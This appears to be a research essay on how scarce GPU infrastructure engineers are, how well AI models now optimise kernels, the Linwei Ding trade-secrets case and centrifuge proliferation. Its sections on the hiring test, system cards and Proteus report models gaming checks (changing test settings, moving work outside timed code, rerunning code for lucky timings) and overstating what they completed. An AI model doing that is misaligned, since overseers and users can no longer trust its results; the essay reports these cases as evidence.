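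This doesn't fit the idea that the market has identified the people who make cheap training possible. An inspector who monitored the best-paid infrastructure engineers in China would mainly be watching people who work on serving chatbots and coding tools. Some of their knowledge carries over to training, since faster serving kernels also speed up reinforcement learning. Pay may also understate how rare training skills are, because very few employers need someone who can keep a run on 10,000 GPUs going, and less competition among employers lowers pay.

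Employers differ a good deal in what they are buying:

- ByteDance wants people who can keep training and serving stable at enormous scale, where a 10% speed-up saves a fortune.
- Tencent is catching up by hiring established teams from outside.
- Alibaba and Baidu already employed many distributed-systems engineers from their cloud businesses and moved some of them across, so they have rarely driven up pay.
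- Start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax want the most from every chip, and their demand has risen sharply.
- Chinese chip makers offer cash raises of about 45% plus shares that may soon be worth something.

The transfers at Alibaba and Baidu are the most important evidence on scarcity. If cloud engineers can move into AI infrastructure without long training, the pool of possible recruits is far larger than the current number of specialists. But Leiphone doesn't report how well the transferred engineers perform, and running a cluster is easier to learn than writing a fused communication kernel.

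Engineers who know CUDA still get the biggest raises when they change jobs, at least 80%, compared with around 50% for those with experience of Chinese chips. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) covers advertisements from six Chinese companies. One ByteDance post is for an expert in speeding up inference with CUDA, while another gives priority to people who have worked with Huawei's Ascend or Cambricon's chips. Moonshot was looking for people to buy cloud computing and data-centre capacity and to run the two together. American labs want similar skills. According to Leiphone, inference, kernels and performance work account for nearly all of OpenAI's recent openings, and Anthropic has more than ten such posts.

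### Five to ten years, or a good graduate

The co-founder of a technology start-up told Leiphone that only 5% to 10% of infrastructure engineers get a real pay premium. Most of them, by this account, have five to ten years' experience in distributed systems, high-performance computing, search and recommendation, or databases at large internet companies. They learned to move data between thousands of machines before large language models existed. The co-founder considered it unreasonable for a newcomer with a year or two of experience to ask for double pay.

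A senior engineer at another start-up gave an example of the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. According to the engineer, straightening the fibre-optic cables in a server and loosening the ties around them can make it 10% to 20% faster, and only someone who has done the work would know this. Sharp bends do weaken the signal in optical fibre, so the claim may have some basis, but a gain that large is hard to believe as a general rule.

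DeepSeek does not fit well with the claim that this skill takes five to ten years to develop. In early 2025 it had fewer than 140 staff, with an average age of 28, and most had worked for less than five years (Wenxuecity repeats these figures from earlier reports). One core member interned at Nvidia in the summer of 2023 but chose to join DeepSeek instead. DeepSeek's backer, High-Flyer, is a quantitative trading firm, which also values fast code. In July 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would at least double the size of every department, and Huxiu counted 33 roles in seven categories, including research and operations, all of them open to interns.

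Job advertisements suggest the same. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience in technical posts, compared with 5.5 at American labs. The Chinese average rises to 3.4 if only advertisements that state a figure are counted. Nearly a fifth of the Chinese engineering openings were for students or recent graduates. These averages don't show that a graduate can write a communication kernel, because they cover all technical staff and Wu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to China's system of campus recruitment. But Shanghai AI Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室) also recruited from the class of 2026 specifically for distributed training frameworks, high-performance computing and AI compilers, which suggests it expects to train such people itself.

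The recruiters' figure of five to ten years is compatible with DeepSeek's hiring of graduates if experience means time spent on a large cluster rather than total years of work. A gifted graduate at DeepSeek could test ideas on thousands of GPUs from the first month, while a database engineer elsewhere might need a decade to see comparable problems. Five to ten years would then be the usual time needed to qualify, and DeepSeek would show that a selective employer with enough chips can shorten it considerably.

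Research scientists depend on large clusters in much the same way. 智能涌现 says companies are bidding for a "recipe", meaning the choices of model size, data mixture and training method that a researcher has learned from costly failures. One full experiment on a base model can cost tens of millions of yuan. A headhunter estimates that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training. Companies judge these people partly by whether they have trained models on 10,000 GPUs, which gives them experience in both infrastructure and research. Some of the recipe leaks in job interviews, before a candidate changes employers.

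### How many people wrote DeepSeek's code

According to Leiphone, a large company's infrastructure department usually has at least 50 or 60 people, divided into kernels, training, inference and networking. Start-ups have about twenty. An all-round technical leader heads the team, with two or three leading specialists and about twenty experienced engineers underneath. If ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu each have at least 50 infrastructure engineers, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax each have 20, the seven companies have at least 260 in total. The true number could be several times higher, because 50 is the minimum for a large department.

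The credits in DeepSeek's public code allow a check on the figure of twenty.

| Library | Purpose | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEP | Traffic between experts | 9 |
| *DeepGEMM* | Matrix multiplication, including MegaMoE | 9 |
| DualPipe | Pipeline schedule | 3 |
| FlashMLA | Attention | 2 |

The 23 credits belong to 14 people. Seven worked on more than one library, and one worked on all four. One of DualPipe's three developers is the company's founder, which again makes it hard to separate the engineers from the people who decide what to build. Fourteen people would be about a tenth of DeepSeek's reported staff in early 2025. However, the lists for DeepEP and DeepGEMM come from 2026 versions and may include people who joined later.

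Author lists leave out the people who ran the cluster, built the storage or wrote the unreleased parts of the training framework, and they don't show who designed a kernel and who fixed it. So 14 is closer to the number of people who wrote the best-known components than to the number DeepSeek needed to train V3.

A small group of authors also doesn't mean that nobody else could have done the work. On the day DeepSeek released DualPipe, four researchers at Sea AI Lab published a simplification of it. Network engineers at Tencent and at Ant Group, the payments company, have written separate improvements to DeepEP. Two people wrote FlashMLA, and five Chinese chip companies and AMD now have versions for their own hardware. In December 2025, ten months after DeepEP's release, *UCCL-EP*, a paper by Mao and 11 colleagues, described a portable alternative that works with chips and network cards from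 several manufacturers. By then, an inspector monitoring DeepEP's nine authors would have had to add at least twelve people.

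## Anthropic's hiring test and AI systems that write GPU code

Leiphone's interviewees thought good infrastructure engineers needed five to ten years of experience, while DeepSeek hired recent graduates. Anthropic has more direct evidence on how long the skill takes to learn. Since early 2024 it has given more than 1,000 applicants the same kind of optimisation problem, and it has worked with those it hired. It has also given the problem to successive versions of its model, Claude. Tristan Hume, who designed the test and is a lead on Anthropic's performance optimisation team, describes the applicants' and Claude's results in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026).

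### A test on a simulated chip

In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train and launch Claude 3 Opus. It had secured new clusters of GPUs and of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and was expecting a large cluster of Amazon's Trainium chips, but it did not have enough performance engineers to make good use of them. Hume asked for applicants on Twitter, and more promising candidates replied than the company could interview. Hume then spent two weeks designing a four-hour take-home problem for applicants.

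Applicants write code for an accelerator that exists only as a Python simulator, and they try to make the program finish in as few clock cycles as possible. The simulated chip resembles a TPU and has the features that make such chips hard to program. The programmer has to move data into fast memory by hand, one instruction can act on eight numbers at once, and the chip can start many operations in the same cycle if the programmer packs them into one bundle. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), one programmer's account of the public version, lists the limits per cycle: 12 calculations on single numbers, 6 calculations on groups of eight numbers, 2 loads from memory, 2 stores and 1 operation that controls program flow.

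The program has to move a batch of items through a tree, working out at each step which branch an item takes next. Hume chose a problem that didn't involve deep learning. Most performance engineers had never worked on deep learning and could learn the details on the job, so requiring that knowledge would only have shrunk the pool of candidates.

*Anthropics Compiler Challenge* explains what makes the problem hard. Twelve single calculations do the work of one and a half group calculations, so a program that wastes nothing performs the equivalent of 7.5 group calculations, 2 loads and 1 flow operation in every cycle. Balancing the totals over the whole program is fairly easy, but keeping that balance in each of about 1,000 cycles is hard, because the programmer has to choose from a vast number of ways to select operations and run them at the same time. Keeping a GPU's matrix circuits, memory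 and network busy together is a similar problem.

The test helped Anthropic hire dozens of engineers, including most of those on its performance team when Hume was writing. They got the Trainium cluster running and worked on every model since Claude 3 Opus. The top scorer among those who answered on Twitter began optimising kernels immediately and worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study.

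This is good evidence that the skill doesn't take a decade to learn. Someone with a talent for low-level programming can be useful at a leading lab within months, at least when experienced colleagues and large clusters are available. It is weaker evidence that many people could do the job. Anthropic hired only a few per cent of those who took the test, and the test-takers were already a self-selected group who had chosen to spend an afternoon on an optimisation puzzle, so the ability seems rare.

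### Claude's results

Anthropic lets applicants use AI tools on the test, as they would at work. By May 2025, more than half of applicants would have scored higher by handing the whole problem to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of the human solutions written within the four-hour limit. Hume started a second version at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. That version worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in less than an hour.

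Opus 4.5 then stopped and reported that memory bandwidth made further progress impossible. Most people reach the same conclusion, and a rough calculation shows why. The public version of the test runs a batch of 256 items for 16 rounds, according to *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the rules for a leaderboard run by the investment firm Paradigm. If each item needs one load per round, the program needs 4,096 loads, which take 2,048 cycles at two loads per cycle. A faster program has to avoid some of the loads, for instance by keeping the few nodes near the top of the tree in fast memory. When Hume told Opus 4.5 how few cycles were possible, the model found a way around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best human score for a two-hour attempt, set by someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

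| Who or what | Time and conditions | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code for the two-hour test | – | 18,532 |
| Claude Opus 4 | many hours, extra computation | 2,164 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 30 minutes | 2,160 |
| GLM 5.2 | 3 hours | 1,990 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ordinary session, about equal to the best human in 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours, extra computation | 1,579 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 2 hours | 1,523 |
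| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours, extra computation | 1,487 |
| GLM 5.2 | 48 hours | 1,404 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours, improved software around the model | 1,363 |
| One programmer, February 2026 | no time limit | 1,218 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

The Gemini result comes from *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, which describes an evolutionary method in which a model repeatedly changes a program and the software keeps the best versions. Fifteen rounds cost about $3. Thirty more barely improved the score, which was by then close to the 2,048-cycle limit. The GPT-5.4 result comes from *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, in which the user typed only about five short sentences, mostly to stop the model from finishing early. GPT-5.4 eventually reached 1,347 cycles, and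 Claude Opus 4.6 took over and got to 1,280.

Hume wrote in January 2026 that the fastest human solution written without a time limit was substantially better than anything Claude had produced. In the notes published with the test, Anthropic (2026) declined to say by how much, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Fable 5's 999 cycles beat the human record. Paradigm also warns that its figures for models come from single runs and may not be reproducible. Programmers had been posting their solutions online for months before those runs, so later models may have learned from them.

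### Cheating on the test

Anthropic received several apparently excellent solutions on the day it released the test. Every solution below 1,300 cycles was invalid, because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. For example, the simulator contains code for several processor cores, but Hume had set their number to one. A model could write a program for many cores, get no speed-up, and then change the setting as if it were a bug. Paradigm now uses a contestant's code only to generate a list of instructions. Its own software runs them on nine new random inputs and counts the worst result.

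Anthropic has seen the same behaviour in its other tests. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a task in which the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. In some attempts, it moved the calculation into a function that ran outside the timed part, so the timed part only looked up the answer. Anthropic excluded these attempts from the scores. In ordinary performance work, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments after it had finished optimising, most of them repeats of identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, but its own notes put the typical time at about 7.58, so the 1.4% improvement was noise.

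An engineer who can't tell a real speed-up from a false one gains little from a model that produces both.

### Kernels for real chips

Anthropic's system cards also include a kernel-optimisation task, with estimates of how long a human would need to reach each speed-up. A fourfold speed-up corresponds to about one hour of work, 200-fold to eight hours and 300-fold to forty. Speed-ups this large imply that the starting code is very slow, so they don't measure how much a well-tuned kernel could still gain. The cards report each model's best result.

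| Model | Best speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with experimental software around it | 427× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 372× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 431× |

Opus 4.6 with better software around it did about as well on the task as Mythos 5, which was released later. Anthropic had stopped running the task by the time it published the card for Mythos 5.1, because models had passed the highest human baselines on many of its automated tests and the results no longer affected its risk assessment.

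The test of speeding up a small model's training shows steadier progress. Anthropic found in June 2026 that earlier results had depended on which type of processor a run happened to get, so it repeated the test on fixed hardware. Opus 4 averaged a 4x speed-up, Opus 4.5 averaged 16x and Mythos 5 averaged 70x. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

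Gains are much smaller when the starting point is good. PyTorch's developers built KernelAgent, a free system in which several AI agents write and tune kernels together. The developers report that on the 100 first-level tasks of KernelBench, a public benchmark, its kernels ran 1.56 times as fast on average as those from PyTorch's own compiler, and were faster on 65 tasks. The generated kernels reached 89% of the speed that an H100's memory and arithmetic allow, which leaves little room for anyone to improve them.

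Google was among the first companies to use such a system on its own training code. In 2025 it used AlphaEvolve, which relies on the same evolutionary method as the $3 experiment, to speed up a kernel used to train its Gemini models. But in February 2026, *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* still described expertise in kernel programming as limited and the shortage as a critical bottleneck.

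*Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (Li, Khudia and Jin, September 2026), published by the data company Databricks, describes Proteus, a system that writes a separate kernel for each size of input a model receives. Human engineers rarely do this because it would take too long. On B200 chips, Proteus's kernels for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones in vLLM, a widely used free program for serving models.

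The team first had to stop Proteus from producing false results. Some kernels looked fast because they reused compiled code from an earlier attempt. Others bundled many operations into one launch while the baseline still launched each one separately, and some worked well only on the input sizes in the visible tests. The engineers timed the kernels and the baseline in the same way with more than one clock, cleared leftover code, kept some tests hidden, and flagged speed-ups that the chip could not physically achieve. These checks have to run on real GPUs, in isolation and more than once. Li and colleagues concluded that writing kernels had become the easy step, and that the system's progress was limited by how quickly they could establish that its output was trustworthy.

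One kernel examined in detail gained less speed than the headline range. It updates the memory of a linear-attention layer, and the original took 0.025 milliseconds. The first valid version was slower, but about the thirtieth took 0.018 milliseconds. The best speedup for any one input size was 1.6-fold. Attempts to speed it up further in C++ failed.

A faster kernel also speeds up only its own share of a model's work. If a kernel takes 10% of the running time, making it 5.2 times as fast speeds up the whole model by about 9%. For this reason, AMD redesigned its kernel-writing agents to tune whole workloads instead of single kernels, with a final check on the complete system, as described in *GEAK v4*. It is also unclear whether Databricks uses Proteus for its customers, because Li and colleagues call reliable, production-ready versions of such systems "a challenging frontier" and end by inviting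 engineers to apply for jobs.

### What engineers at Anthropic still do

Hume had to redesign the hiring test again after Opus 4.5. The first attempt used one of the harder kernel problems from Hume's own work, rearranging data in a TPU's registers without several reads competing for the same part of memory. Opus 4.5 found a solution Hume had not considered, rewriting the program so that the data needed no rearranging. After Hume ruled that out, the model still solved the problem when it had more time to reason. Hume attributes this to the amount of material the model could learn from, since engineers on many platforms have struggled with this problem and written about it.

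The version that worked consists of puzzles, modelled on a series of programming games, that use a tiny and very odd instruction set. Opus 4.5 did badly on them, and people did better. Hume regrets that the test no longer resembles the job, and says the old one worked because it was like real work, while the new one simulates novel work.

If Hume is right, AI systems help most with engineering that many people have already described in public. DeepSeek's reports and code libraries add to that material. A model should be less useful on a new chip with little public code, and one of Anthropic's examples is consistent with this. An employee asked Mythos Preview for a tutorial on applying GPU optimisations to a different accelerator. The employee caught four factual errors, and when asked to triple-check, the model found four more, including a function that did not exist and a pipeline schedule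 with its stages in the wrong order. In the same session, the model reported that a training run had finished because it had mistaken the target number of tokens for the number processed.

According to Hume, performance engineers at Anthropic still have plenty to do, including debugging difficult faults, designing systems, analysing performance, working out how to verify correctness, and simplifying the code Claude writes. Those who borrowed DeepSeek's code still had to do much of the same work, such as finding out why a training run diverged.

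AI systems have started doing that work too. *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. It also found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Anthropic chose these examples itself, and it was about to sell shares whose value depended on such abilities.

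A better measure is CoBench, an internal test in which a model must find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved, using the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at a past date. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scores below that. The company also reports that the model often states guesses as facts and exaggerates how much of a task it has completed, which are serious faults when managing a run that costs millions of dollars.

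### What METR's findings imply about engineering labour

The broadest outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, staffing, training compute and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

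The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of what might slow progress down. That analysis would be the most useful part for judging whether engineers are a bottleneck.

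Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and some of the credit then belongs to the chips. Tadepalli uses a simple model:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems. Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI labour accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

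Anthropic says its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024 and that Claude writes more than 80% of it, but accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the eightfold figure would mean if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Under that assumption, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output in every economic model Kwa tried. Kwa's colleagues partly disagree. Either an eightfold or a twofold gain would imply a large increase in effective labour.

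None of these estimates separates kernel engineering from other programming. Anthropic's June system card comes closest, describing the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". METR's testing of Mythos 5.1, as reported by Anthropic, found a similar pattern. The model was especially strong on tasks with a clear measure of success and plentiful feedback, such as a contest to train a small language model quickly, and below expert level on tasks that require judgement. Kernel speed is about as clear a measure as there is in AI development. Engineers' work is therefore becoming easier to replace sooner than scientists' choice of what to try, although AI is also weak at choosing goals in engineering.

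The job market does not yet reflect AI's ability to write GPU code, and it may never do so. Pay for infrastructure engineers in China was still rising in October 2026, and Hume wrote that Anthropic needed more of them. Making kernels easier to produce may even increase demand for people who can check and combine them. Employers are also changing how they recruit. OpenAI ran an open machine-learning contest, Parameter Golf, partly to find recruits. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that coding agents helped more people take part but made entries harder to review and credit. It adds that the contest could still reveal "exceptional machine learning taste and persistence".

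### Who can use it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google benefit most. They have unreleased models, can use enormous amounts of computation on one problem, and own the clusters needed to check the results. Their customers come next, with some restrictions. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the public as Fable 5, with added safeguards that send some requests about developing advanced language models to an Opus model instead. This may not hinder users much. On the hiring test, Opus 4.8's code ran in 1,378 cycles, much slower than Fable 5's but much faster than any person's after two hours of work. Users can also ask for help speeding up an isolated kernel without saying what it is for.

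A project that wanted to hide from AI companies would need a model it could run on its own machines. Such models are behind but usable. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, took 48 hours to reach 1,404 cycles on Anthropic's hiring test. In January, Anthropic was still inviting people who could get below 1,487 to apply for a job. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ranks models by how much of a set gap they close in a contest to make a small training run more efficient. Fable 5 closed 81.7%, Opus 5 closed 53.6%, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 closed 52.2%. The older Kimi K2.7 closed only 7.2%, and GLM 5.3 set no record. The better open models can therefore do a good deal of this work, and the difference between generations is large.

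AI has given nearly everyone access to one part of the skill, which is making a well-defined kernel run fast on a common chip when a computer can check the answer within seconds. A competent programmer with a few GPUs and an open model can now do work that required a specialist in 2024. Languages such as TileLang had already made this work easier.

Much of what DeepSeek did for V3 had no such quick check. Its PTX trick could pass every test on one cluster and still give wrong results on another. An AI system may propose a hundred number formats in an afternoon, but testing them still takes long training runs. A small team doing this kind of engineering still needs a large cluster and someone who can recognise when a plausible result is wrong.

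## Two precedents: the Google trade-secrets case and the gas centrifuge

A project that lacks experienced infrastructure engineers could hire them from a leading lab or obtain the lab's documents. In May 2022 Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying the company's documents while negotiating a job with a Beijing start-up. The gas centrifuge is an older and better-studied example from nuclear engineering, and it spread to about twenty countries despite efforts to control it. Neither Ding nor A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, would have appeared on a list of leading scientists.

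### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on the software platform of Google's AI data centres, and his work included writing software that made GPUs run efficiently. He was therefore an infrastructure engineer, and The Wire China's account of the trial describes him as mid-level. The indictment lists seven categories of trade secrets, which fall into three groups.

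| Technology | Material in the indictment |
|---|---|
| TPUs, Google's own AI chips | Internal specifications of the chip; design and performance of the machines and systems built from it; design documents for the software that manages the chips and connects them |
| GPU systems | Design and performance of Google's custom GPU machines; design documents for the software that connects GPUs and assigns them work |
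| SmartNIC, a card that takes over networking tasks from a server's main processor | Specifications for a custom chip on the card; design documents for its networking software |

The material deals with the same problems as DeepSeek's engineering, such as moving data quickly between chips and keeping thousands of them busy. None of the categories concerns a model's architecture, training data or learning algorithm. Ding later proposed to build a cluster management system in China. Such software decides which jobs run on which chips.

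Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Pasting removed the authors' names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software used to recognise confidential documents. He uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022. The Wire China puts the eventual total at more than 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors identified 2,425 as containing trade secrets.

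In June 2022 the start-up, Rongshu, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, more than the average infrastructure engineer in China earned even in 2026. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. One of Zhisuan's documents said the company had experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024. The final charges were seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all fourteen in January 2026. That August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*,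 2026). Chhabria found only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

On 1 September, Ding received a prison sentence one day short of a year, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

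### Whether the files would have been enough

The two sides at the trial disagreed about what a reader could do with the documents. The prosecution said its expert witnesses had shown that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate the system or even parts of it. Nobody tested either opinion. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had opened the files after uploading them or sent them to anyone.

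Both experts could be right, because design documents can save a competent team years of failed attempts and still be of little use to anyone else. Zhisuan had two full-time employees, plus a part-timer who helped with finances and marketing. Much of the material also described hardware that a start-up could not make. When Ding and Rongshu's chairman planned a supercomputer, they wanted to buy Nvidia chips, and the TPU documents would have been of limited help with those. The GPU documents were more relevant, but Google had written them for its own custom machines. They also only described software, so somebody would still have had to write it.

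Chinese employers were not very impressed by Ding's experience either. Before Rongshu, a recruiter had put him in touch with six companies in China, with little success. Meituan thought he had too little experience developing for GPUs. Another company's technical department worried that Google builds so much of its infrastructure itself, and integrates it so closely, that its engineers may struggle elsewhere. If so, some of what an engineer learns at a large lab is knowledge of that lab's own tools, and a covert project that hired one would get less than it expected.

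In November 2023 Ding told investors that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built, or could build, a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. About two years later, Meituan trained LongCat-Flash on tens of thousands of accelerators without his involvement. An inspector should therefore be wary of scarcity estimates from people selling the skill.

Ding also understood that he could legally take some of his knowledge with him. In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell the company's software group about an internal Google library, and asked whether it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". Laws against stealing trade secrets do little to stop a project from hiring an experienced engineer who brings no files.

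### How Google found out

Google had far more information about Ding than any treaty inspector is likely to have about an engineer. It logged file transfers, logins and badge scans. But one of its systems recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, and the defence said that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the documents. In early December 2023 the company noticed 66 suspicious uploads, and an investigator questioned Ding by video. Ding was in China at the time, while his former intern was scanning Ding's badge at a Google building in California. Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted the files, and the investigator closed the case.

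Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google about Ding's presentation to investors in Beijing. Google then searched his earlier activity and found the rest of the uploads. He had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and the FBI searched his house on 6 January.

The tip worked where the interview had failed, which supports the view that a treaty should make it easy for people to report what they know. Checks on employment might have exposed Ding even earlier, since he had spent almost five months in China from October 2022, accepted a senior post there and then founded a company. But those checks would have had to cover mid-level infrastructure engineers, because a list of research scientists would have omitted him.

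Such people may be harder to catch than Ding's case suggests. Ding exposed himself because he needed investors, whereas an engineer who joins a secret government project has no reason to speak at a conference. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and more careful thieves are less likely to end up in court records.

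### Small teams and the gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound so fast that the heavier form of uranium drifts towards the wall. The gas nearer the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235, the form needed for bombs and most power stations. A plant passes this gas through many centrifuges in turn to enrich it further. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

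*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp as saying that by the 1960s "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. In Kemp's description, the plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million at 2014 prices.

Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Fourteen countries had managed with "a minimum of technical and human resources", according to a passage quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp concludes that technology stopped being a serious barrier in the 1970s and 1980s. American officials had seen the danger much earlier. Around 1960, the contractor Union Carbide judged in a report that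 a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb, had tried centrifuges and failed. Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *Zippe's Centrifuges* that the project gave all of its centrifuge work to Jesse Beams's laboratory at the University of Virginia. In 1941 that work received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, the method that eventually replaced it. The project abandoned centrifuges in 1944 because Beams could not make them reliable enough.

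Two prisoners in the Soviet Union, the German physicist Max Steenbeck and the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe, solved the problem in the early 1950s with a few changes. They let the rotor spin on the tip of a needle, which almost eliminated friction. They used loose bearings so the rotor could find its own balance, whereas Beams had tried to force it to turn about a fixed axis. They drove it with electromagnetic fields, as in an electric motor. Most of these solutions had existed since around 1900. The Americans had the materials and the theory during the war but lacked a better design.

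The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956. Wood, Glaser and Kemp write in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that American intelligence agents intercepted him, and that he eventually agreed to repeat the Soviet work at the University of Virginia, where Beams had failed. He did so in 1958 and 1959, and the progress reports, which included diagrams and photographs, were unclassified. When the United States tried to make the technology secret in 1960, European researchers could continue without American permission.

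Zippe's career could support either view of how know-how spreads. The Americans had to bring over someone who had already built the machine, which suggests that experience mattered. But the main improvements can be described in a few sentences, and once they were public, other countries could build centrifuges without Zippe.

### Khan, and what Libya lacked

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch engineering firm that did contract work for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company. In 1974 he gained access to classified centrifuge designs, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, and he also learned from some of the scientists who had pioneered the technology. Enrichment is measured in units of separative work, and each centrifuge could do an estimated 2 to 5 units a year. A simple uranium bomb needs roughly 5,000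 units, so Pakistan would have needed 1,000 to 2,500 centrifuges to make one bomb a year.

Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and later said the country first succeeded in enriching uranium in 1978. Like Ding, Khan had access to secret documents through a technical job well below the top of the organisation. But Pakistan's government gave Khan money, staff and time, while Ding had a few employees and was still looking for funding.

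Libya's experience shows that designs are not enough, even for a government. It bought centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's smuggling network but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Kemp told MIT News that the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, had been held back by their own institutions. An inspector looking for a covert project might therefore learn more by finding the person who organises the engineers than by finding each engineer.

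Kemp's history may make centrifuges look easier than they were, since countries that gave up early probably left fewer records. Experts also dispute his conclusion that governments should worry less about controlling technology and more about why states want weapons. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* notes that this question has divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

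### Knowledge that documents do not carry

In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi came close to the opposite conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They studied bomb design and interviewed designers at American laboratories. The designers relied heavily on judgement gained from older colleagues and from comparing their predictions with the results of nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that this judgement could die out if countries stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough. A later generation would then have to reinvent much of the skill, even if it had the old documents.

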